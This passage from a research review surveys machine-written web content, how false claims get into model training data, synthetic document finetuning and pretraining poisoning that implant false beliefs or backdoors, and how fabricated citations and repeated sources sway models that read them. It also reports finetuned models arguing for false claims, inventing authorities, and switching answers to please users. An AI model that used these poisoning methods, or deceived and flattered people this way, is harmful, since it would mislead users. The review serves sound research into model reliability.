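| Study | Material | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
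|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in the same snapshot | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English Common Crawl pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in the same snapshot with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
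| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January–July 2026 | 21% (mostly machine-written sites only) |

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They then ran Open Pangram, a free detector from the company behind the one in the newspaper studies, and corrected for its errors. In simplified form, the correction is

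true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

The study measured false positives on pages from before 2022, when the web had hardly any machine-written text, and detection rates on collections of text whose origin was known. Its statistical model estimates these rates and the true share of machine-written text together, for different kinds of pages. By its estimate, the share was 24% in August 2026 and has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Nearly four-fifths of the increase since the end of 2021 came from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations.

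The stated margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Open Pangram wrongly flagged as machine-written 28.5% of the older pages that mixed English with another language. On text with no English, it caught only 36% of machine writing, and the test material came from 2023 models. The researchers used a second detector on pages with English text, but in their fitted model it hardly distinguishes machine text from human text, so the result depends heavily on Open Pangram. They expect some of their assumptions to make the estimate too low. The figure for English-only pages is more reliable, and more relevant to a dataset like FineWeb that keeps only English.

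Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same detector on 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl and flagged only 10%. They did not correct for the detector's errors. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72%, the formula above would raise their figure to about 13%, still far below 33%. Another part of the gap comes from short pages, which Visokay and colleagues left out. They excluded 42% of all captured pages, and if none of those contained machine-written text, 13% of all pages would be about 22% of the rest. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues also used a stricter threshold, which presumably missed more machine-written text. They flagged about 1% of English pages from before 2022, compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues.

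The 35% figure for pages published after ChatGPT's release is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, according to a methodological note from Pew Research Center, which published the study. But Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also estimated about 35% in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, using the Internet Archive's earliest copies of newly archived pages. They ran a commercial version of Pangram on each page's longest paragraph. They did not correct for errors either, and a shared weakness in the Pangram detectors could affect both studies.

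He and Govindan used a different detector and classified whole sites. The share classified as mostly machine-written rose from 2% in late 2022 to 25% in early 2025, then fell to 21% in early 2026. The fall is probably an artefact, because their detector misses text from newer models. When they generated test sites with nine models from 2026, it missed every site from five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Machine-written sites also reach models through search. In 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, 44% returned at least one such site in the top ten results.

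Filtering may raise the machine-written share further, because filters remove many short pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 15% for the shortest pages they included and 30% for pages of 300 words or more. This comparison assumes that the detector works equally well at all lengths, which is doubtful.

A machine-written page may contain nothing false. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of machine-written text in a month's sample and the rate of false statements, but they had only about three years of monthly samples and could have missed a moderate link. These studies show that a large amount of machine-written text reaches the filters, but they don't measure how much of it cites an invented authority.

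### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but is nonsense, an error that has spread from old journals to the output of language models. A pseudonymous chemist noticed it in a paper in 2022, and the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several others (Retraction Watch, 2025). Magazinov suggested that it came from a badly scanned 1959 article in which "vegetative" appeared in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right.

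Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found digitization errors in two papers from the 1950s that produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". A second likely origin is mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique. The phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. The publisher Elsevier at first defended its use in one of them and later issued a correction.

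The researchers tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. Penedo and colleagues report that GPT-3's developers applied a quality classifier and deduplication to their Common Crawl text, so if the researchers are right, the phrase got past both.

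The evidence for this route is indirect, because the researchers could not search GPT-3's training data for the page where it learned the phrase. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger reasons that the error must have entered with GPT-3, because older models don't produce it. But GPT-3 is also much larger, and larger models memorise more rare text, so the older models may have seen the phrase without learning it. The prompts also came from the papers themselves, so GPT-3 may have been reproducing a bad scan, which alone would not count as belief in the sense used here. The tests don't show that language models wrote any of the 22 papers, and the two from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3.

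Nobody invented an expert in this case, but appearing in scientific journals gave the phrase similar authority. The phrase was unusually easy to trace because it is so distinctive. A false claim about compost tea in ordinary words would be much harder to trace. Removing a known error is difficult too. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would also delete the articles that explain why it is wrong.

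### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know little about the training data of most leading models. Penedo and colleagues note that even the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral, who released their models' weights, did not release the data. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so Common Crawl is only a rough guide to what they collect. These companies' filters may check sources or remove much more machine-written text than the open pipelines do, but outsiders cannot verify this. *SynthSentry* (2026) recommends assuming that any large crawl contains an unknown amount of model-written text.

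Testing a closed model's completions, as Snoswell and colleagues did, provides some evidence of what was in its training data. But models don't memorise everything, so one can fail to complete a phrase it was trained on, and a successful completion does not show which page the phrase came from.

Open corpora allow a more direct test, because researchers could search them for the experts on Press Gazette's list. Anyone can download FineWeb or search an open model's training data with OLMoTrace. ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus, also has a search tool, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) covers full-text search of training data more generally. FineWeb's original 96 snapshots stop in 2024, so the newer data behind *Olmo 3* would be a better place to look. Finding an invented expert there would prove that the text had passed the filters, but only a training experiment could show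 whether it changed what the model believes.

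## What training on false documents does to a model's beliefs

A language model trained on enough documents that treat a false claim as true usually comes to believe the claim. If the claim is plausible, the belief behaves much like the model's genuine knowledge. The invented experts in these documents seem to contribute little, since removing all of them made no difference in the most direct test so far. Most of this evidence comes from finetuning in which half of the training documents treat a single false claim as true. On the web, only a tiny fraction would, and the little evidence on that case suggests weaker effects.

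### From repeated words to usable facts

The easiest way to predict the next token is to learn which words occur together. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) examines how relying on co-occurrence distorts models' factual recall. In a hypothetical example on the project page, a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. Finetuning designed to remove the bias helped models memorise the rare facts in the finetuning data, but didn't help them recall other rare facts.

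Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, asked whether a model that has learned such a pairing knows the fact. They made up countries, capitals and the animals those capitals were famous for, and finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on ten differently worded statements of each fact, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". They then computed two ratios:

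comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | the same words)
negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the fact should have both ratios well above 1. The finetuned models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, so "Copperton" was almost as probable after "is not" as after "is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered every simple question about the facts, but only 38.8% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

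The researchers also tried text that conveys a fact indirectly. A passage might assign a colour to each of three cities and then describe Andoria's capital as green. The wrong cities appear as often as the right one, so co-occurrence doesn't reveal the answer. After training on such passages, the same model answered 92.5% of the combined questions correctly. Plain repetition therefore teaches a model to assert a claim, but the model needs other kinds of text to learn to use it.

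### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model, one claim at a time. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and then criticised and revised them. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag in front of every synthetic document. Without these measures, the finetuned model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

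They chose claims of four kinds, which differ in how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Kind of claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Could a probe tell it from true statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In two of five cases |
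| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The researchers tested whether the beliefs generalized by setting tasks in which the claim mattered but was not mentioned. For example, one model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). It had to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models used the false claim in most of the practical tasks, except when the claim was egregious. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

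The researchers challenged the finetuned models in three ways. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another language model argue against the claim for four turns. Some of the finetuned models tried to persuade the other model, citing details from the training documents. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead of training on it, the model also often used it in tasks, but tended to give it up when challenged.

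More reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, sometimes mentioned that 350°F is the common advice and then settled on 450°F. The researchers tested only up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, which is short by current standards, so newer models might do better. In several model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

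The researchers tested internal representation with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The table gives the results of their stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones on any subject. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false claim, since the probe may be responding to the style of the synthetic documents, which contain unusually many words expressing surprise.

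Belief in a false claim usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious claims needed more. The best predictor of whether training would implant a claim was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before finetuning. A false claim about compost tea should therefore be much easier to implant than one about gravity, because less of the model's knowledge contradicts it.

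### Whether the experts in the documents matter

One of the implanted stories credits a Dr Elena Marconi with discovering in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices related to Fibonacci numbers. When the researchers asked the finetuned model to debug a trading program, it proposed building this effect into the program and cited Marconi's research, although the request had not mentioned her. The model had learned the fabricated authority together with the claim, but this doesn't show that the authority strengthened its belief in the claim.

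Slocum and colleagues tested the argument's fourth premise, that the authority adds to the belief, by having Claude change the authorities in their finished documents and as little else as possible. One version replaced the fictional authorities with well-known real people and institutions, a second used believable fictional ones, and a third had no affiliations or other marks of credibility. The models believed the claims equally in all three cases.

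A fourth version replaced the technical language with everyday words, which did weaken belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to choose between two detailed technical accounts, one true and one false. But the rewording changed much more than the documents' apparent expertise, and often made them more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

This is the best evidence from training on the fourth premise, and it counts against the premise. It is not conclusive, because the researchers made the comparison only with their full corpus. With tens of thousands of documents in agreement, belief may already be about as strong as the tests can measure, and the researchers note that scores on simple open questions are close to the maximum. A respected name might make more difference with 1,000 documents, when belief is only beginning to form, or when documents contradict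 each other. A model that reads an expert's name in its prompt, rather than in training, may also react differently.

Other features of the documents mattered more. Slocum and colleagues took a set of poor documents, some with placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Belief in the claim rose substantially when the documents stated it more directly or were more consistent with the rest of the story, and much less when they were made more realistic.

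The researchers tested whether variety mattered by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. With a single prompt, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these were just as likely as the others to answer direct questions about the claim falsely, but much less likely to apply it elsewhere. This agrees with the results on Andoria and Copperton. If fifty websites paraphrase the same press release, a model may learn to repeat its claim, but it is more likely to act on the claim if recipes, product reviews and forum replies also rely on it.

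An invented expert's name may add nothing to each document's effect on a model, but it can still strengthen the model's belief by increasing the number of documents that repeat the claim. Newspapers print marketing advice partly because it comes with a named expert, and other sites then copy the newspapers.

In experiments by Sutradhar and Roger, a model given a false fact invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated. If a developer deleted every invented expert from the training data but left the false claims, the model would therefore probably still invent experts in its answers.

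### How a model can learn which sources to trust

In other experiments, models did learn more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. In a definition such as "R xyz Cleopatra", the tag R stood for the source, and the rest identified xyz as Cleopatra. This report uses R and U for readability, but the real tags were also random strings, with no prior meaning.

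In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions and on questions and answers about the hidden people. Definitions tagged R were always right, so if the data contained "R xyz Cleopatra", the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Definitions tagged U were always wrong, so after "U abc Socrates" the answers about abc did not fit Socrates. The model could predict the answers better by using the R definitions and ignoring the U definitions.

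In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new people, each marked with one of the two tags, without any questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for preferring either tag, but it later answered questions about people more accurately when their definitions had carried the tag R. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag in the second.

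The effect was small but persisted across 20 runs with different random strings. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. It also grew as the researchers made the tags better predictors of accuracy in the first stage. When the researchers asked directly for a hidden person's name, the model did better on definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those tagged R, a result that remains unexplained. This anomaly disappeared when they combined the two stages into one.

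These results can be reconciled with Slocum and colleagues' null result. In the experiment with tags, the tag was the only clue to which definitions would help the model predict other text. When Slocum and colleagues compared kinds of authority, each model saw only one version of the documents, and those documents all supported the same claim. Nothing in the finetuning data trained the model to learn more from a document that quoted a Stanford professor than from one that quoted nobody.

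It is more puzzling that pretraining had not already taught Llama to favour well-known institutions. Perhaps it had, but the effect was too small to notice beside that of so many documents. Or an institution's name may be a poor guide to accuracy on the web, where false quotations name the same universities as true ones. In that case, fabricated authorities would weaken the signal that could help a model discount them. To test whether a model can learn to trust a reliable source, researchers could train it on text in which one institute's claims always agree with other documents, then add a false claim from that institute. If such learning worked at scale, source labels might also be a useful remedy.

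### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues tested several warnings in plain English, which ought to work better than a random tag because the model has already learned what "false" means. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. The simplest stated at the top of each document that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something untrue. A longer one listed the document's false parts, and another introduced it as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

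The model could understand the warnings, since it easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when the researchers asked. It either didn't use this ability during training or learned the claims anyway. Zhang and colleagues' negation test suggests a possible reason. The sentences that state the claim are the same with or without a warning before them, and training makes them more probable either way. If a model can learn to complete "Andoria is not" with "Copperton", a single disclaimer several paragraphs earlier is unlikely to make much difference.

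The researchers found one method that prevented the belief altogether. They trained the model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend that the false story was true. The instruction included the story and stated that it was false. Once they removed the instruction, the model gave its usual, correct answers. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document worked less well.

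Labelling hoaxes may therefore not make them harmless. A model could still learn the claim from a satirical article with a disclaimer, or from an archived hoax with a note above it. But the tests used thousands of documents that asserted the claim throughout, so they don't show that a fact-check, which mentions a claim to refute it, has the same effect.

### Corrections, and what survives them

Correcting the text works better than adding a warning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts from January 2020 about the Australian bushfires. The posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text,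 and ran each version three times. They then gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires.

Of the 36 answers generated after training on the false posts, 15 contained the false claim that police had arrested people for arson. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on the corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on the neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were responses to the 10 requests, out of 12, that did not mention arson.

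Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so searching a model's answers for "183" would miss more than half of the cases. The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct figure of 24, 58.3% of answers asserted arson arrests, compared with none when the text gave 183 but described the charges accurately.

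Tian and Rizoiu also tested how much a false belief affects decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used them in a game where a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities. The rule relies only on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, their answers led the rule to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true statements. The training text consisted of short templated statements, so these models may have learned little more than which words go together.

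Later training on the true facts restored the right answers but not always the ability to use them. In one experiment, corrected models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game their yes-or-no answers led to the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Models that had received the same correction without ever learning the falsehood scored 88.4%. The corrected models had lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions. They had not kept the old belief, since they rarely chose the false capital.

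The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Models trained this way scored 82.7% after the correction. Web text is more like this case, because it usually contains correct information as well as the false claim.

### From concentrated falsehoods to scattered ones

Finetuning experiments use far higher concentrations of false text than the web contains. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, even the 5 million tokens at the upper end of Slocum and colleagues' range would be one token in three million. Few invented experts appear in nearly as many documents as these experiments use. Those on Press Gazette's list had appeared an average of about 20 times each, though other sites will have copied some of those articles. The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents doesn't apply directly to pretraining, where false documents are scattered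 among billions of others that may contradict them or cause the model to forget them.

The stage at which a model is trained on false documents also matters. Slocum and colleagues trained a finished chat model, whereas web text enters a model before post-training, the finetuning that turns it into an assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, compared training at these two stages. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of the answer "real". After they finetuned the finished chat model Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about unrelated subjects, that probability rose from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter and from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company from science fiction. If web text had this effect, each invented expert in it would make a model more likely to believe that the others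 were real.

This general credulity almost disappeared when the researchers trained an unfinished model on the documents and did the post-training afterwards. The resulting model rated unrelated made-up names only 5 percentage points more likely to be real than a comparison model not trained on the documents did. But it gave the invented names in the documents themselves about a 95% chance of being real, compared with 53% in the comparison model. Finetuning a finished model therefore probably explains the general credulity, but not the belief in the documents' own inventions. However, the documents made up about half of the text in the added training, and the post-training was much lighter than what companies use.

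Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied lower concentrations. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included a small amount of text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the two names swapped.

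At the lowest dose, one token in 100,000 (about half a million tokens, given the model's size and training budget), the largest model preferred the promoted company in 63.7% of cases, compared with 52.5% after clean training. After post-training on clean data, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%, so most of the effect was gone. Larger models kept less of it than smaller ones. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a conversation, which is true of most web articles, no measurable effect remained in the largest model, even at a hundred times the dose.

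It isn't obvious why post-training removed this preference but not the belief in Nutter and colleagues' invented names. Nutter and colleagues' documents were far more concentrated, and no other text contradicted them, whereas Graf and colleagues' models were trained on plenty of ordinary text about both companies. Those models were also tiny by current standards, and a slight preference between two manufacturers is weaker than a belief that something exists. If contradiction is the important difference, claims about obscure subjects should survive post-training better than claims about famous ones.

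In a *Nature Medicine* study of medical text, Alber and colleagues (2025) concluded that medical language models are vulnerable to false training data. According to Tian and Rizoiu, the study compared models trained with and without the false text, and had clinicians judge the harm in the generated passages without knowing which model had written them. This tests more than whether a model repeats a planted sentence, but harmful text alone doesn't show that the model would defend the claims when challenged.

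Souly and colleagues (2025) are often cited for a much lower threshold. They found, as Graf and colleagues report, that about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model, whatever the size of the model or its training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. It isn't a belief in the sense used here, since the model behaves normally without the trigger and need not assert or use any false claim. A rare trigger also has little competing text, whereas a false claim about vaccines or soil competes with everything else in the training data on the subject. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many articles it would take to make a model believe an invented expert's claim. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is closer to a trigger in this respect, because hardly any other text used the phrase or contradicted it, which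 may be why models picked it up from so few papers.

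## How named sources sway a model that reads them

A claim far too rare to change a model's weights can still affect its answer if the model has a search tool, because it only has to read the claim once. Invented authorities seem to matter more in a prompt than in finetuning, where removing them made no difference. In most experiments, models follow a false claim in their prompt more often when the text credits it to someone of higher standing. But repeating a claim from a less credible source is enough to overturn this preference.

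### An invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spend too long at a screen. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it. They named the lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates as "lying loser", and gave a nonexistent university in a nonexistent Californian city as the affiliation. They stated in at least one preprint that the whole paper was made up, and in the acknowledgements they thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

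By April 2024 chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real disease, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions.

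Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how text passes through Common Crawl into training data, and she mainly credits that route. The dates fit retrieval much better. The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024, the first preprint on 26 April and the second on 6 May. For a model to learn about the disease in training and repeat it in April, its developers would have had to crawl the posts, filter them, train the model and release it within about six weeks, which normally takes many months. Copilot and Gemini could search the web while answering, and Osmanovic Thunström also mentions live web access. Several chatbots corrected themselves after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026. Web search would explain this, though the developers may also have intervened.

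The cause of ChatGPT's early answers is harder to identify, because a user who names and describes a disease gives the model all the information it needs to go along with the user. Newer models could also have learned the name in training by 2025, when chatbots were still suggesting the disease.

The case also offers limited evidence about authority. Any answer from before 26 April can only have drawn on the blog posts, because the preprints, which named an academic author, did not exist yet. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university because she expected institutions to carry more weight, but she did not test this by inventing a second disease with no university attached.

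The confession in the preprint had no effect, possibly because the models never received it. Search tools often pass on only an abstract or a few paragraphs. Three researchers, who could have read the full preprint, cited it in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted their paper in March 2026. Until then, a chatbot that searched for the disease could find a paper by real researchers, in a real journal, that presented it as genuine.

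### Professors, physicians and first-year students

To isolate the effect of authority, researchers must keep the claim fixed and change only who makes it. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added one line attributing an answer, such as B, to a person of a certain rank. They used four ranks in each field and had each person endorse either the right answer or a wrong one.

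The pattern is clearest for an eight-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. Without an endorsement it answered 54.3% correctly.

| Who endorsed an answer | Change if it was right (points) | Change if it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
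| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model answered only 18.7% of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, and it was more confident in its answers than before. Oddly, the model also did worse after a first-year student endorsed the right answer (first row). It may have treated the student's low rank as a reason to choose something else. Two of Google's Gemma models reacted the same way.

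Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. Their method can't really support this, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the reasoning models probably had no chance to reason first. Without help, the models scored only 18% to 36% on the algebra questions, where guessing among five options gives 20%, and a model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to accept a professor's.

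The researchers also looked for this deference inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity on correct answers written in the style of an expert or a schoolchild, with no titles attached, and computed the average difference between the two. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity as it ran, mistaken physicians swayed it less. This suggests that models process an expert's title and writing style in related ways, so a fabricated quotation might gain credibility from its style even if its author has no impressive title.

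Current commercial models also give more weight to sources that appear credible. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took questions that the model had already answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The models sometimes switched to that answer whoever supported it, but far more often for experts, textbooks and other apparently credible sources than for the user. In another version, they attributed the sentence to a source that was supposedly right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose.

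Politeness to the user does not fully explain why these models changed their answers. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly adopted the source's. Models also adopted the user's wrong answer about as often when the prompt stated that only a private grader would see the response as when it did not.

The experts in these prompts had no names. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) tested something closer to the invented experts in newspapers. GPT-5.1 questioned nine models about eight textbook subjects, such as natural selection. Its fourth question asked the model to comment on something fictitious, for example a nonexistent "Professor Eleanor Vance". A panel of three models graded the answer's accuracy from 0 to 1. The score fell below 0.5 in 18% of the dialogues, so most answers stayed fairly accurate.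 An answer can also score badly for reasons other than accepting the fiction, so the 18% does not measure how often models accepted it.

Baxi also reports that rejecting the fabrication strongly predicts a model's overall robustness. But the correlation is negative (−0.82), so models that handled the fabrication more accurately tended to score lower on robustness. This may be because the robustness formula divides by a term that grows with one measure of accuracy.

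A model can assess Professor Vance's thesis without believing that she exists. Sutradhar and Roger examined this difference in Qwen3-8B with a technique that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. When the unmodified model processed a false fact from its prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. A small model can therefore register a claim as false and still use it in an answer.

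### True claims with false citations

In most of these tests, the authority supported a wrong answer. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, separately varied whether the claim was true and whether the citation was real. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true. They presented each claim once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, which gave 220,564 prompts, and also tested the claims without citations. Another model, given the correct labels, judged whether each of the seven tested models had answered wrongly.

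Fabricated citations raised models' error rates on true claims. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 17.6% without a citation to 37.3% with a fabricated one, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32.1% to 47.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 13.0% to 16.3%. Khurana and colleagues call true claims with fabricated citations the worst combination for every model, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B did worse on false claims with no citation (42% errors) than on true claims with a fabricated one (24%).

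Fabricated citations made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B *less* likely to go wrong on false claims, by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points. An odd citation seems to make these models more likely to reject the claim it accompanies, which helps when the claim is false and hurts when it is true. This explanation is more likely than simple deference to citations, which should have helped the models on true claims. Many of the citations were odd by design, since half came from a different field than the claim. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, so a tendency to reject claims with odd citations can't by itself explain their results.

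Real citations raised the error rate on true claims too, in six of the seven models. In GPT-5.4 mini the increase was 15.6 points, compared with 19.6 for fabricated citations, so most of the effect in that model came from the presence of a citation, whether real or fabricated.

The general-knowledge claims, which produced the highest error rates, have a further problem. The researchers took them from a Wikipedia-based dataset that has no academic citations, so they built the "real" citations from authors, journals and years in the other three fields. These citations do not support the claims, so they are fabricated authorities too, and comparing them with the invented ones gives little evidence of whether models can recognise a genuine source.

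Journal prestige had no consistent effect on error rates, whose averages varied by at most 3.7 points across four tiers of journals. This agrees with the null result on credibility in finetuning but seems to conflict with the effect of a physician's rank. The difference may arise because the journals covered a narrower range of authority. Even a minor journal has some authority, whereas the lowest rank in the medical test was a first-year student. A model also has to know a journal's reputation to be swayed by it, but the word "physician" states the rank directly.

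### Repetition against rank

A search usually returns several pages, which may disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied such conflicts with made-up people, buildings and companies, so that the models had no knowledge of their own to fall back on. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were also invented, and included government registries, local newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. Thirteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to choose between the tables. The researchers measured the effect of the sources as

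preference for x over y = P(A | table A from x, table B from y) − P(A | both tables without sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the detail in table A. They presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the overall order was governments, then newspapers, then people and social media. None of these sources exists, so the results are good evidence that a fabricated authority can make a claim more convincing to a model that reads it. The argument's fourth premise is therefore better supported for retrieval than for training.

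But repetition could reverse the order. The researchers gave the models a government table and a conflicting one from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| Social media version | Average shift in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| One table that credits two accounts | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 |
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 |

When the table appeared twice, all the models switched to the social media version, even when both copies came from the same account. Naming a second account without repeating the table did not change the models' choice. A careful reader should give more weight to a second source than to a second copy from the same source.

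A few operators run thousands of content farms that copy and paraphrase each other, so their pages could outweigh a single official page in a model's prompt. But the experiment used exact copies in short tables, and paraphrases may have a weaker effect.

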